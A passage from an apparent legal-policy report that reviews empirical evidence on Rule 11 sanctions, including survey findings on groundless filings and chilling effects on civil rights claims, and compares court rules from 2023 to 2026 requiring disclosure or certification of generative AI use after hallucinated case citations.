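A typical Rule 11 dispute took lawyers and judges some work, but not much. In Spokane's federal court, Hess found 110 requests for sanctions over seven years. Lawyers filed 172 briefs about them, and judges held hearings on 54, usually while hearing another motion. In the Center's five districts, judges explained most of their rulings in written opinions, but the discussion of Rule 11 averaged only one to two and a half pages.

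Some requests appear to have been stock paragraphs that lawyers added to other motions. Depending on the district, 15% to 36% of the requests and orders in the Center's files lapsed without a ruling. The Center thought judges might have been putting off sanctions until the main issue was settled, after which nobody needed a ruling. It also suggested that lawyers might have been putting more boilerplate requests into motions to dismiss or for summary judgment, some so routine that they required no attention. Hess's files are consistent with the boilerplate explanation, since 61% of the briefs asking for sanctions in federal court and 89% in state court also argued about something else. However, a brief can make two serious arguments, so these figures do not show how many requests were boilerplate.

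Ninety-five percent of judges said that at least some requests for Rule 11 sanctions were themselves groundless, and 31% said that many or most were. A lawyer who files such a request signs it, certifying that they made a reasonable inquiry into whether the opponent broke the rule. Even lawyers who were thinking about Rule 11 and knew its penalties signed accusations that judges considered baseless. In Spokane's federal court, lawyers asked for sanctions over sanctions motions more often than over any other type of motion. Half of the judges in the Center's survey said that a request usually worsened needless hostility between the lawyers.

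All of this paperwork comes from accusers and the people defending themselves. The defensive paperwork that people fear from attestations comes earlier, when a signer writes a memo to the file, saves search printouts or has the client sign a statement of the facts in case someone later asks for proof of an inquiry. Nobody appears to have measured how much of this Rule 11 produced. Hess counted 28 sworn statements that lawyers filed in federal court after an accusation. They averaged about five pages, with exhibits averaging 13 pages. Those exhibits were nearly twice as long as the accusers', which suggests that records were useful. But Hess did not report whether lawyers had made those records in advance or would have kept them anyway.

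The missing measurement also affects the survey results. A lawyer who spent an extra hour documenting research that was already complete could truthfully say that Rule 11 had increased their work before filing. Some of the 71% and 63% who reported more inquiry may therefore have been describing defensive paperwork.

### After the penalties softened

The 1993 amendments made sanctions optional and added the safe harbor, so they provide a rough test of whether fear of sanctions had kept groundless papers out of court. If that fear had deterred many such filings, their number should have increased after the amendments.

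Few judges thought Rule 11 had made lawyers check more before filing. In *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, Shapard, Cort and colleagues (1995) asked judges who had served under the old rule how the problem of groundless litigation had changed about eighteen months after the amendments. Sixty-eight percent said it was the same, 14% said it was smaller and 9% said it was larger. Ten years later, in *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views*, Rauma and Willging (2005) surveyed 400 judges, of whom 278 answered. Among those appointed before 1992, 25% said the problem was smaller than before the amendments and 7% said it was larger. About 85% of all respondents said groundless litigation was no more than a small problem when the plaintiff had a lawyer.

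Arguments about sanctions did decline. Forty-five percent of the longer-serving judges told Rauma and Willging that the safe harbor had reduced Rule 11 activity on their dockets, while 5% reported an increase. Hoffman also describes a marked drop in Rule 11 cases. On this evidence, the reform eliminated much of the litigation over sanctions without an increase in groundless filing large enough for most judges to notice. Mandatory sanctions had probably added little to the checking lawyers already did out of duty, habit or fear of losing.

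Rule 11 as a whole may still have had an effect, since the duty and the possibility of a penalty both survived the reform. Shapard and colleagues pointed out that most judges and lawyers still wanted some version of the rule, and inferred that people who saw only a small problem believed Rule 11 was keeping it small. That inference is slightly too strong, because a judge could want the rule available for a few outrageous cases without believing that it restrains everyone else.

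The judges' impressions also conflict from survey to survey. In 1990 about three-quarters said groundless litigation was at most a small problem. In 1995, after the penalties had been softened, only 60% said so, yet hardly any judges in that survey said the problem had become worse. By 2005 the figure was 78% even among judges appointed before 1992. Differences in the questions may explain some of this, since the 1990 survey asked about the judge's district and the later ones asked about the judge's own docket. In 1995 Congress was also considering a bill to reverse the amendments, and the questionnaire set out the arguments for and against it, which may have made the problem seem more pressing.

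Opinions also varied with the respondent's role. In the 1995 survey, 39% of lawyers who usually represented plaintiffs said there was no problem with groundless litigation in their cases, compared with 10% of those who usually represented defendants. Judges tended to prefer the version of the rule then in force. Most wanted to keep the mandatory version in 1990, but by 2005 only 5% preferred it and 87% preferred its replacement.

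The surveys are also hard to compare because what counted as "groundless" changed between them. Judges in all three were told to count papers that did not meet the requirements of Rule 11, but the 1993 amendments relaxed those requirements by letting lawyers flag factual claims that still needed evidence. A complaint that counted as groundless in 1990 might therefore have been acceptable in 1995, even if the lawyer had done the same amount of checking.

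Even a perfectly consistent judge sees only the filing, not the work behind it. Kritzer and Zemans note that nobody had counted groundless filings before 1983; the reformers just asserted that there were too many. To measure a change, researchers would have had to read random samples of filings from before and after each amendment and decide which ones had adequate support. That is hard to decide, and Kassin's experiment showed how often judges disagreed about it. Hallucinated citations are much easier to count, because researchers only need to check whether each cited case exists.

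## Do sanctions and certificates discourage legitimate work?

The surveys asked about groundless papers that Rule 11 might have kept out of court. Critics of the 1983 rule worried that lawyers might also hold back legitimate papers, because they couldn't tell where a judge would draw the line between a bold claim and a frivolous one. The advisory committee had foreseen this effect. *Environmental Litigation and Rule 11* (Tobias, 1992) quotes its assurance that the rule was "not intended to chill an attorney's enthusiasm or creativity."

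### The critics' argument

Tobias, a law professor, was concerned mainly about civil rights cases. So were two other professors, Georgene Vairo and Nelken, who wrote about them in *Has the Chancellor Shot Himself in the Foot* (Nelken, 1990). Someone who sues over discrimination often can't prove the employer's motive without seeing the employer's records, and usually has no right to see them until the suit is under way. The legal theory may also be untested. One Spokane lawyer told Hess that civil rights and environmental law had grown out of ideas that people first considered "extreme, if not totally blasphemous."

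The lawyer who brings such a claim may have to pay the sanction personally. If the claim succeeds, much of the benefit goes to later plaintiffs who pay that lawyer nothing. A lawyer who thinks the claim is sound may still decide that it isn't worth the risk, especially if money is short. Tobias (1989), in *Rule 11 and Civil Rights Litigation*, concluded that judges should severely curtail enforcement of Rule 11 in civil rights cases, or that the rule should be repealed or changed.

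Even an impartial judge can frighten lawyers who can't predict the ruling, and Kassin's experiment showed that judges couldn't predict one another's rulings. Some judges also sanctioned lawyers for positions that were correct, as lawyers had feared. The Federal Judicial Center found 69 published appeals from 1984 to 1989 in which a higher court reversed a sanction. In about 13 of them, the higher court held that the sanctioned claim or defense was correct. That is a small number for six years, but lawyers read published opinions and could see from these that they might be right and still have to appeal a sanction.

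### Civil rights cases in five districts

The Federal Judicial Center tested the complaint against case files from its five districts. The first three columns of figures below give its estimates of Rule 11 activity by type of case, and the last two show how often judges imposed sanctions when they ruled.

| District | Activity in civil rights cases | Activity in contract cases | Activity in tort cases | Sanction rate, civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers | Sanction rate, everyone else |
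|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 6.9% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7% | 28% |
| District of Columbia | 3.6% | 3.5% | 1.9% | 12% | 22% |
| Northern Georgia | 5.6% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 17% | 28% |
| Eastern Michigan | 6.3% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 26% | 32% |
| Western Texas | 6.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% | 23% | 33% |

Rule 11 came up more often in civil rights cases than in contract or tort cases in all five districts, although the gap with contract cases in the District of Columbia was trivial. Yet in every district, judges sanctioned civil rights plaintiffs who had lawyers, or the lawyers themselves, less often than they sanctioned other people. The combined rates, calculated from the Center's counts, were roughly 19% for the civil rights group and 28% for the others.

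The lower rate suggests that judges weren't unusually harsh on these plaintiffs. It could also mean that opponents made weaker accusations against them. A lawyer still has to answer a weak accusation, and a client with little money may not be able to pay for that work.

Tobias read the record differently. He wrote that in many districts judges were nearly three times as likely to sanction civil rights plaintiffs as other litigants. His ratio makes sense if he was counting sanctions per case filed. In Arizona, Rule 11 came up about three times as often in civil rights cases as in cases generally. Once it came up, judges imposed sanctions at about the usual rate, so a civil rights case was about three times as likely to lead to a sanction. But across the five districts, only 26 of the 57 sanctions in civil rights cases fell on plaintiffs who had lawyers or on their lawyers. Many of the others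 fell on defendants or on plaintiffs without lawyers.

Elsewhere the results were mixed. Hess reports that judges in the Third Circuit granted 45% of requests for sanctions against civil rights plaintiffs with lawyers and 9% of those against other plaintiffs with lawyers. However, the task force had only about 25 requests from civil rights cases of any kind. In eastern Washington, civil rights suits by people other than prisoners made up 5% of cases and 20% of requests for sanctions. Judges granted one of the eight requests against plaintiffs with lawyers in these suits, about the usual rate.

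### Were the sanctioned arguments reasonable?

Low sanction rates would not be reassuring if the few sanctioned lawyers had made respectable arguments. Thomas Willging, a researcher at the Federal Judicial Center, therefore read the file of every civil rights case in the five districts that had ended in a sanction. In his opinion, judges had not sanctioned any good-faith argument for changing the law. The lawyers hadn't presented their arguments as new, and they had ignored or hadn't known about the contrary precedents.

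One of the more persuasive arguments he found came from a Texas case. A divorced mother wanted a court's permission to move her children to another county. Her former husband, a state legislator, invoked a law that gave legislators an almost automatic postponement of their cases. She sued in federal court, claiming that the law denied her due process, and reluctantly named two state judges as defendants. The federal judge awarded the judges $1,500 because her side had missed an appeals court decision that required her to exhaust her state court remedies first.

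On Willging's account, lawyers who do their research have nothing to fear from a case like this. But the claim in this case was serious, and overlooking one decision was enough to bring a sanction. Untested claims usually take more research than routine ones, which gives the lawyer more chances to miss something. Willging was also only one reader, and at least one judge in the files took the critics' worry seriously. After ordering an Arizona plaintiff and his lawyer to pay $6,000, the judge withdrew the award against the lawyer to avoid a chilling effect on others, and made the plaintiff pay under a different law.

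All of this evidence comes from filed lawsuits. If the critics were right, lawyers never filed the claims that mattered most, and the absence of those claims would have made the courts look more lenient. Suppose that lawyers have 100 untested claims and judges would sanction 20 of them. The lawyers drop the 50 that look riskiest, including 15 of those 20. Judges then sanction five of the remaining 50. The sanction rate has fallen from 20% to 10%, but lawyers have also dropped 35 claims that judges would not have sanctioned.

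### Claims that lawyers gave up

Judges are poorly placed to notice claims that were never filed. Only 5% of the 503 judges who answered the Federal Judicial Center's question thought that Rule 11 had impeded the development of the law. One judge suspected that the rule had made lawyers less willing to push for change but added, "I am not in a position to prove this." The Center recognized that lawyers might have a different view and mentioned a survey of them that was then under way.

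The 1991 survey that Kritzer and Zemans analyzed asked lawyers whether, in the past year and primarily because of Rule 11, they had advised a client not to pursue a suit with some merit, advised a client to settle to avoid a suit that would be hard to defend, or turned away a paying or pro bono (unpaid) client. Of the lawyers surveyed, 18.3% said they had done at least one of these things, ranging from 10% in eastern California to 29% in northern Mississippi.

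The lawyers the critics had in mind were more likely to answer yes. Kritzer and Zemans's estimates imply that lawyers who specialized in representing civil rights plaintiffs had about three times the odds of answering yes compared with other plaintiffs' lawyers in general practice, after accounting for location, firm size and experience. Lawyers in practices of three or fewer had about 1.7 times the odds of those in mid-sized firms.

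Hess asked more directly about claims with merit, and compared his results with those of a survey that Nelken had run in northern California.

| What lawyers said Rule 11 had done | Eastern Washington, federal court | Spokane, state court | Northern California, federal court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made them less willing to argue for a change in the law | 11% | 20% | 13% |
| Led them to refuse a case they thought had merit | 15% | 10% | 14% |
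| Led them to leave out a claim or defense they thought had merit | 23% | 14% | 15% |

A quarter of the federal lawyers in eastern Washington also said they were less willing to bring civil rights claims. There were only 41 of them, so each percentage in the first column represents at most ten people. In the Third Circuit, only 5% of lawyers said the rule had discouraged them from trying to change the law.

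These surveys are the best evidence that Rule 11 deterred legitimate claims, but they can't show how many people with such claims were kept out of court. The lawyers may have misjudged which claims had merit, and a client whom one lawyer turned away may have found another. The survey that Kritzer and Zemans used also combined several decisions in one figure, including advising a client to settle a suit that would be hard to defend, which may be good advice. Still, in both of Hess's groups and in northern California, at least one lawyer in ten reported refusing a case that they thought was good, and it is hard to dismiss those reports as mere complaints.

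Novelty alone doesn't seem to have deterred lawyers. Tobias studied environmental litigation, which also pushes the law in new directions, and found that Rule 11 had not dissuaded potential plaintiffs from suing or pressing their cases. Judges had published 14 opinions applying the rule in environmental cases, compared with his estimate of about 500 in civil rights cases. These counts prove little alone, since they don't account for the number of suits of each kind. Some environmental groups had millions of members and comparatively large budgets, which may have made the risk of a sanction easier to bear. Together with the answers from small practices, this suggests that Rule 11 had a modest chilling effect, mostly on people who couldn't afford to risk a sanction.

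The advisory committee came to a similar view in a 1991 letter quoted by the Federal Judicial Center. It called the criticisms of the rule "frequently exaggerated" but accepted that the rule occasionally caused problems for people with novel legal arguments or with facts they could confirm only after filing. The 1993 amendments helped both groups through the safe harbor and the option of marking factual claims for further investigation. *Rule 11 Recalibrated* (Tobias, 1991) had already reported signs that judges were applying the old rule better in civil rights cases. *Civil Rights Plaintiffs and the Proposed Revision of Rule 11* (Tobias, 1992) described the planned changes as a marked improvement, though perhaps not enough.

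### Stigma, vague rules and AI

Critics argue that AI certificates, too, will discourage legitimate work, by deterring lawyers from using AI sensibly and people from submitting filings they could not have written without it.

Within months of the first court orders on AI use, Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) wrote in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* that they expected lawyers, already cautious about technology, to respond by using less of it. Grimm is a retired federal judge, and the other two are professors of computer science. They complained that some orders didn't make clear which tools they covered. A lawyer might not know whether to report using Grammarly to polish a paragraph, or a legal database with AI search that carried no risk of inventing a case. Each judge's order was also different, so lawyers had to find out which one applied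 and follow it or risk a sanction.

In *Rule 11 Is enough*, Baskerville, a trial lawyer, describes how disclosure rules can discourage legitimate use of AI. Some Colorado judges require a first-page notice on any filing that AI helped to write, along with the page and line numbers of the AI-generated parts. Baskerville often has an AI tool write a first draft, then deletes sections, rewrites sentences, rearranges the arguments and adds research. By the end, he says, he can't tell which lines he would have to report. His client pays for the time he spends trying to work it out, or for a slower draft if he avoids the question by not using AI. He also worries that marking the passages could reveal confidential material, because clients sometimes send him AI-generated work that ends up in a filing.

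Baskerville adds that some lawyers may avoid AI because they fear the stigma of admitting to it. Presumably they expect a judge to think less of a brief with a notice on its first page. Some suspicion would be useful if it led the judge to look up the citations, but it would be unfair to discount a sound argument that the lawyer had checked with care. Doing so would also give lawyers who hid their use of AI an advantage over those who disclosed it, and the notices would then become a worse guide to which papers AI had helped to write.

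Both articles predict these effects without measuring them. Baskerville uses AI often and enthusiastically, and he doesn't name any lawyer who has given it up because of an order. Kassin's 1985 method would work well for studying stigma. Researchers could give judges the same brief, with a notice of AI use on half of the copies, and compare how persuasive the two groups found it and how many citations they looked up. To measure deterrence, researchers would also have to ask lawyers what they had stopped doing, as the Rule 11 surveys did.

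### People without lawyers

Self-represented litigants may benefit the most from AI but also have the most trouble meeting a certificate requirement. Grossman and colleagues argue that a chatbot could help people research and draft court papers they couldn't otherwise manage. But these people are also less likely to have the paid databases and specialized tools that lawyers use. When Grossman and colleagues asked a free version of ChatGPT in 2023 for a Tennessee case about a noisy dog, it named a real Texas case about medical malpractice. A lawyer with a database subscription could find the error in a minute. Someone without a subscription might have to visit a law library, or might not know that the answer needed checking.

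A certificate can make this harder even for a person whose filing is sound. The first federal order on AI, from a Texas judge, required everyone to certify either that AI would draft no part of their filings or that a human would check whatever it drafted, "using print reporters or traditional legal databases." The judge warned that he would strike any filing by a party who had not submitted the certificate, so even a litigant who had never used AI could have a correct filing struck.

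Judges have used certificates against self-represented people before. They ordered ten Arizona prisoners, without first giving them a chance to explain themselves, to certify their compliance with Rule 11 in every later filing. In the five districts it studied, the Federal Judicial Center found 34 orders that judges issued on their own initiative without giving that chance, 19 of them against people without lawyers. Careless enforcement thus put self-represented people at risk too, although most of the debate about chilling legitimate work was about lawyers.

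Grossman and colleagues are concerned about access to the courts, but they see no problem with requiring self-represented litigants to disclose AI help. They compare this to existing rules in some places that require disclosure when a lawyer secretly drafts a litigant's papers. The comparison is reasonable, but if disclosure carries a stigma, the requirement would stigmatize the people with the lowest status in court. They also suggest that court websites post a plain notice about the need to check every citation, which would give these litigants useful information without requiring them to disclose anything.

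Policing disclosure could cause further harm because AI-detection software makes mistakes. Grossman and colleagues describe an experiment in which one such tool wrongly attributed essays by non-native English speakers to AI because the essays had a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. A court that relied on a tool like this to catch undisclosed AI use might accuse immigrants who had written every word themselves.

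### Whom should a certificate deter?

A certificate that stops a lawyer from pasting unchecked chatbot research into briefs has worked as intended, and this is no more a chilling effect than deterring a frivolous lawsuit. The objection that certificates discourage legitimate work has force only when they deter people who would have used AI carefully.

How many careful people a certificate discourages probably depends on what they have to certify. Lawyers dropped good claims under Rule 11 partly because they couldn't tell in advance what a judge would call frivolous. A rule that makes them identify AI-generated lines has the same weakness, since an honest lawyer can't be sure of having complied. It is much easier to tell whether a cited case exists. A lawyer who has opened every case on the list can sign a verification certificate with little fear, whatever tool produced the list. Signing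 takes that lawyer a few moments, but a lawyer who hasn't looked must either do the work or lie to sign. Requiring lawyers to certify more, such as that each case supports the argument, brings back some of the uncertainty, because lawyers often disagree about what a case means.

A universal certificate would also remove the stigma. Since everyone has to sign it, signing it doesn't show who used AI. Nobody has to decide whether a grammar checker counts as AI, and lawyers gain nothing by hiding their use of a chatbot. The certificate also covers mistakes that people make on their own, such as copying a citation from an old brief. However, the judge loses a hint about which papers might need a closer look, and people who never use AI have to sign too. Signing is a small burden for lawyers, because Rule 11 already requires them to do the check they are certifying.

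A certificate requirement is a bigger burden for people without lawyers, who would have one more form to get wrong. Courts could reduce that risk by treating a missing certificate the way Rule 11 treats a missing signature. Under that rule, the court must strike an unsigned paper unless the person who filed it signs promptly after being told of the omission. Litigants would still have to vouch for their citations, but no one would lose a case over a forgotten form.

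## What do courts now require people to certify about AI, and does it add anything?

Courts that have written rules on AI since 2023 ask for different things. Some ask filers to say whether they used AI, some ask them to sign a statement that the result is accurate, and some only repeat a duty filers already had.

### Four designs

The simplest rules require filers to disclose their use of AI, but not to certify that they checked its output. In June 2023 the Court of King's Bench of Manitoba, in Canada, directed that when someone has used AI to prepare a filing, "the materials must indicate how artificial intelligence was used." Three days later the Supreme Court of Yukon told parties to name the tool and its purpose. Grossman, Grimm and Brown quote both directions in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, their 2023 critique of the first AI orders.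 A lawyer in Manitoba could comply by disclosing that a named chatbot wrote the argument, without opening any of the cases it cites, and the judge would then have a reason to look them up but no help in doing so.

Other courts require verification, but only from people who used AI. Judge Michael Baylson of the federal trial court in Philadelphia ordered anyone who had used AI "in any way" to disclose it and to certify the accuracy of "each and every citation to the law or the record." In Shawnee County, Kansas, *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* requires filers to disclose AI content on the first page and certify that they checked it with "print reporters, traditional legal databases, or other reliable means."

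Since June 2026, everyone who signs a paper in Florida's state courts has represented that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited," according to National Law Review's *AI Hallucinations in Court Filings Continue* (2026). This applies whether or not AI was used, as does Ontario's requirement that every factum (a party's written argument) contain a signed certificate that its authorities are authentic. Ontario's signer adds a statement about the authorities to the document, whereas Florida gives a new meaning to a signature the document already needed. A lawyer who doesn't follow rule changes could therefore sign in Florida without knowing they were making this representation, which is the problem Justice Kennedy saw in Rule 11.

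Courts that decide against a new certificate usually issue a reminder instead. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, told filers in 2024 that their papers "shall be carefully checked for truthfulness and accuracy as the rules already require." It added that "I used AI" would not excuse anyone. *New Governance and New Technologies* (Brescia, 2024), a survey of federal AI orders, places such reminders at the mild end of the range.

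Some rules require people to verify AI text but not to sign a statement that they did. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires a party or lawyer to ensure that a "person responsible for the document" has verified whatever AI produced or modified. The court can sanction those who fail to do so, but the rule adds no new statement to the filing. A few judges go further and ban AI. Judge Michael Newman in Ohio forbade using it to prepare filings and ordered lawyers to report opponents who seemed to have used it. The federal court for eastern Missouri barred only self-represented litigants, who have the fewest alternatives, from drafting with generative AI.

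### Who checks, and when?

Verification certificates also differ in their details, and these affect how much checking a signature could represent.

| Source of the rule | When filers certify | Who must check | What the certificate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr, Texas, 2023 | Once, on entering the case | Any human | Language that AI drafts |
| Judge Baylson, Pennsylvania, 2023 | In each paper prepared with AI | Not specified | Every citation to the law or the record |
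| Judge Martínez-Olguín, California, 2023 | In each paper with AI-generated content | The lead trial lawyer, personally | The AI-generated content |
| Judge Wang, Colorado, 2025 | In every paper, with verification only if AI helped to draft it | The filer or another human | AI-drafted language and all legal citations |
| Florida Supreme Court, 2026 | By signing any paper | Not specified | Existence and accurate citation of legal authorities |

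Judge Brantley Starr's certificate was the first in a US federal court, and other judges copied it. Lawyers filed it when they entered the case, before they had written any briefs, and certified that a human "will" check whatever AI drafted. That makes it a promise about future review and hardly an attestation. A lawyer might sign it in January and file a brief full of hallucinated citations in October, with nothing in between to remind them of the promise. Yeary (2026) found the formula still in use in the rules of Judge Olvera in southern Texas, who also requires the certificate at the start of a case.

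Starr's wording also lets the signer rely on a check by any human. That is realistic, since junior lawyers and paralegals do much of this work, but it allows the kind of handoff that failed in *Mata*, where LoDuca vouched for Schwartz's research. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín's order rules this out by requiring the lead trial lawyer to verify the content personally. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* reports Grossman's objection that the lead lawyer in a big case isn't usually the person who checks the citations. Martínez-Olguín also told lawyers to keep a record of their prompts, which would show how they used AI but not whether they checked the output.

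Judge Nina Wang of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado took another approach. Her *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign its AI certificate. Under that rule, Schwartz would also have had to sign in *Mata*. He might have signed as readily as LoDuca did, but he would have been certifying something he had good reason to doubt.

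Wang's text also requires more than Rule 11, because signers certify that the citations refer to real cases, not just that they believe so after reasonable inquiry. A lawyer who checked carefully but missed a fake citation would have satisfied Rule 11 and still signed a false certificate. This should rarely happen, since a lawyer who looks up a nonexistent case will find nothing.

### From Starr's order to Florida's rule

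On May 27, 2023, *The New York Times* reported the fake citations in *Mata*. Starr issued his order three days later. It acknowledged that AI systems had many uses in law but said they should not be used to write briefs, because they made up quotations and citations and, unlike lawyers, had sworn no oath. He invited requests for an exception from anyone who considered a particular system reliable enough for briefs. He later explained that he could already punish lawyers but "would rather have the ounce of prevention" (Gunder, 2024, *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI*).

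Baylson's order followed within a week, and two more came out on June 8. In one, Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade, whose main concern was confidentiality, required filers to identify the AI program and the passages it had drafted, and to certify that using it had not exposed confidential business information. In the other, Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Chicago, required filers to name the AI tool and describe how they had used it. He said he would still treat a Rule 11 signature as a statement that the filers had themselves "read and analyzed all cited authorities."

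These orders drew more attention than their number justified. By February 2024, Law360 had counted 23 of them, covering about 2% of more than 1,600 federal trial and magistrate judges. More than a third of the orders came in the three months after May 1, 2023.

The Fifth Circuit was the first federal appeals court to consider a rule for all its cases. In November 2023 it proposed an addition to the form on which lawyers already certify details like a brief's length. Filers would certify either that they had used no generative AI in drafting or that a human had reviewed all the generated text, including citations and legal analysis. In one of the public comments Brescia describes, the writer compared AI rules to pet rocks and fidget spinners, and predicted that if every risk of this size required a certificate, the certificates would become longer than the briefs. Another commenter thought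 the proposal too weak, because a competent lawyer should not be able to rely on a check by just any "human." A third pointed out that lawyers were citing cases wrongly long before AI and suggested that they certify all of their research. The court dropped the proposal in 2024. Two years later, Florida adopted roughly the design the third commenter had suggested.

Soon afterwards the federal trial court for western North Carolina took the opposite approach and ordered lawyers to certify with every brief that they had not used AI to prepare it. Fuentes withdrew his order after about a year. According to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*, he had come to see it as no longer necessary and slightly burdensome. This was consistent with his original order, in which he wrote that an ordinary signature already meant the lawyer had checked the citations. Withdrawing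 the order therefore removed only the disclosure requirement.

In 2025 judges were still divided over whether to require certifications about AI. In March Judge Kai Scott in Pennsylvania began requiring lawyers to disclose AI use and certify their citations. Two months later Chief Judge Randy Crane in Texas only reminded lawyers of the existing rules. Both orders appear in Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*.

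By 2026 Florida's local trial courts had also set their own requirements. Rabb's *Florida Supreme Court Posts New Rule on AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court called these orders reasonable but complained that together they formed "a patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations." In May the court replaced the orders with the single statewide representation about authorities, which took effect on June 15 and also covers self-represented litigants. It listed penalties for a filing that doesn't match its signer's certification, from a reprimand to contempt, dismissal and payment of the other side's fees. At about the same time, Connecticut's state judges adopted a narrower rule. Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that they told filers to independently verify any citations, authorities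 and evidence produced by generative AI, and threatened to end the cases of those who didn't.

Canadian courts took up disclosure of AI use within weeks of the first American orders. *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) found no AI policy at 167 of the 249 bodies as of July 2026. Of the 82 with a policy, 19 require disclosure and six prohibit some use of AI, such as generating witness statements. The largest group only warns people to be careful and to check citations against reliable sources. The count gives a small licensing board the same weight as a province's main trial court, so it doesn't show what share of Canadian cases each policy covers.

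Disclosure was still spreading when he wrote. The Federal Court began requiring a declaration in the first paragraph of AI-assisted documents in December 2023, several other bodies copied it, and two Quebec tribunals introduced their own versions in late 2025. But Yukon, one of the two courts that started with disclosure alone, added a certification requirement in 2026, and Ontario's certificate does not require disclosure. A court can learn from disclosures which filers admit to using AI, but it still has to look up the cases they cite.

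### Is Rule 11 enough?

Grossman, Grimm and Brown argued in 2023 that the American orders were redundant. Under Rule 11, anyone who signs a filing already certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that the law supports it. Someone who copies cases from a chatbot without checking them has clearly not made that inquiry. Under Rule 26(g), signing the requests and responses that parties use to exchange evidence before trial has a similar effect. Professional rules also require competence, honesty toward the court and confidentiality, and lawyers who break them can lose their licenses. Grossman and colleagues find it hard to imagine what one judge's order would add if all these rules fail to deter a lawyer.

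Grossman and colleagues are mostly right that the duty already exists. A lawyer in a federal trial court must check every citation, even if they have never heard of an AI certificate. Vaden's certificate about business secrets goes beyond Rule 11, but it largely repeats the professional rule on confidentiality. The replies to Grossman and colleagues concern what happens to people who neglect the duty and whether those people know they have it.

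Gunder, a law professor in Idaho, argues that Rule 11 will seldom punish a lawyer who honestly mistakes a chatbot for a search engine. If an opponent serves a sanctions motion, the embarrassed lawyer will almost certainly use the safe harbor to withdraw or correct the filing. The advisory committee's 1993 notes reserve sanctions on the judge's own initiative for conduct "akin to a contempt of court." For those sanctions, the federal appeals court covering New York requires subjective bad faith, and most others also require something close to contempt, such as a knowing falsehood or deliberate indifference to obvious facts.

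Gunder's best example involves Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, whose own lawyer filed citations that Cohen had found with Google Bard, which he thought was "a super-charged search engine." The judge found negligence but not bad faith, and sanctioned nobody. Gunder wrote in spring 2024 that *Mata* was the only generative AI case in which a federal trial court had imposed sanctions, and that even there the cover-up had mattered more than the citations.

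Judges have since become much less forgiving. By June 2026, Rabb writes, hundreds of American lawyers had been sanctioned, reprimanded or suspended over citations to nonexistent cases. At least some of these penalties were imposed under Rule 11. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, acting on its own order to show cause, held that five lawyers for one company all violated the rule by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority, though it spared one of them further sanctions. Rule 11 also reaches further under *Mata* than Gunder allows, since Castel held that signing without any inquiry was bad faith. The gap she identifies still exists for lawyers who check badly or withdraw in time, but it is smaller than it looked in 2024.

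Gunder thinks a standing order could help close this gap, because a judge can punish someone for disobeying an order without relying on Rule 11. That depends on how the judge writes the order. Many orders, including Starr's, warn that filers will be responsible under Rule 11, which seems to bring back that rule's weaknesses. Judges also have an inherent power to punish disobedience, but in some courts they must first find that it was willful, so an honest mistake may still go unpunished. A rule with its own penalties, like Florida's, is more direct. The Florida court wanted to remove any doubt that judges could act against inaccurate filings.

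A certificate can also make it harder to plead ignorance. Peter Kang, a magistrate judge in California, told Law360 that lawyers kept trying to avoid sanctions by saying they hadn't known AI could produce false information. He saw his order partly as a way to educate them, along with people who represent themselves. Once a judge has warned a lawyer about hallucinated citations, failing to look for them starts to look like indifference to an obvious fact. Educating lawyers could therefore strengthen enforcement as well as prevent mistakes. Schwarzer saw the old requirement that lawyers certify they had read a court paper similarly, as a way to take away an excuse.

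Kang's argument supports warning filers more clearly than it supports making them sign something. A court can explain hallucinations in a notice on its website, as Grossman and colleagues recommend. A signature adds proof that the filer received the warning, which is presumably why Starr made people attest that they had read his requirements. But that proof matters less as the risk becomes common knowledge. In March 2024 the judge in Cohen's case was already surprised that anyone could have missed the publicity. A lawyer who still hadn't heard of hallucinated citations by then probably wasn't reading standing orders closely.

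Gunder also borrows law professor Charles Yablon's classification of people who break Rule 11 and puts careless AI users among his "slackers," who neglect research out of laziness, inexperience or simple error. Yablon doubted that heavier sanctions would change their behavior much, since they gain nothing from a bad filing. If he was right, making sanctions easier to impose will do little for this group, and a certificate will have to work by warning them before they file.

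Brescia emphasizes this timing. Sanctions arrive after a court and an opponent have already wasted hours on a fake case, whereas an order that filers meet beforehand may make them think twice. He also sees an advantage in the variation among judges' rules, which others deplore, because courts could compare the results and adopt whatever works best. However, he conceded in 2024 that it was too early to tell whether the orders were having any effect. His contrast with Rule 11 is also too sharp, because lawyers sign under Rule 11 before the judge reads the filing, too, and the committee meant the signature to make people stop and think. The AI orders do add specific instructions, such as checking citations in a legal database, where Rule 11's "reasonable inquiry" leaves lawyers to work out what to do.

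Judges in Arizona had already tried a duplicate certificate in the late 1980s, when they required ten prisoners without lawyers to sign an extra Rule 11 certificate that repeated exactly what their signatures already certified. The judges evidently expected the repetition to accomplish something, but they imposed it on particular people whose earlier filings they had found inadequate, so it worked as a personal warning. An AI certificate that everyone must sign doesn't single anyone out, so lawyers can more easily come to treat it as boilerplate. Whether the prisoners' later filings were any better is apparently unknown, so the episode is a precedent for the method but not evidence that it works.

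Gunder and Grossman's group disagree about Rule 11 but give courts similar advice. Both prefer one court-wide rule over separate orders from individual judges, and Grossman's group wants the public to comment on the rule first. Gunder would also avoid bans and disclosure requirements, and tell filers they may use AI as long as they meet their existing obligations.

### Can a court compel the certificate?

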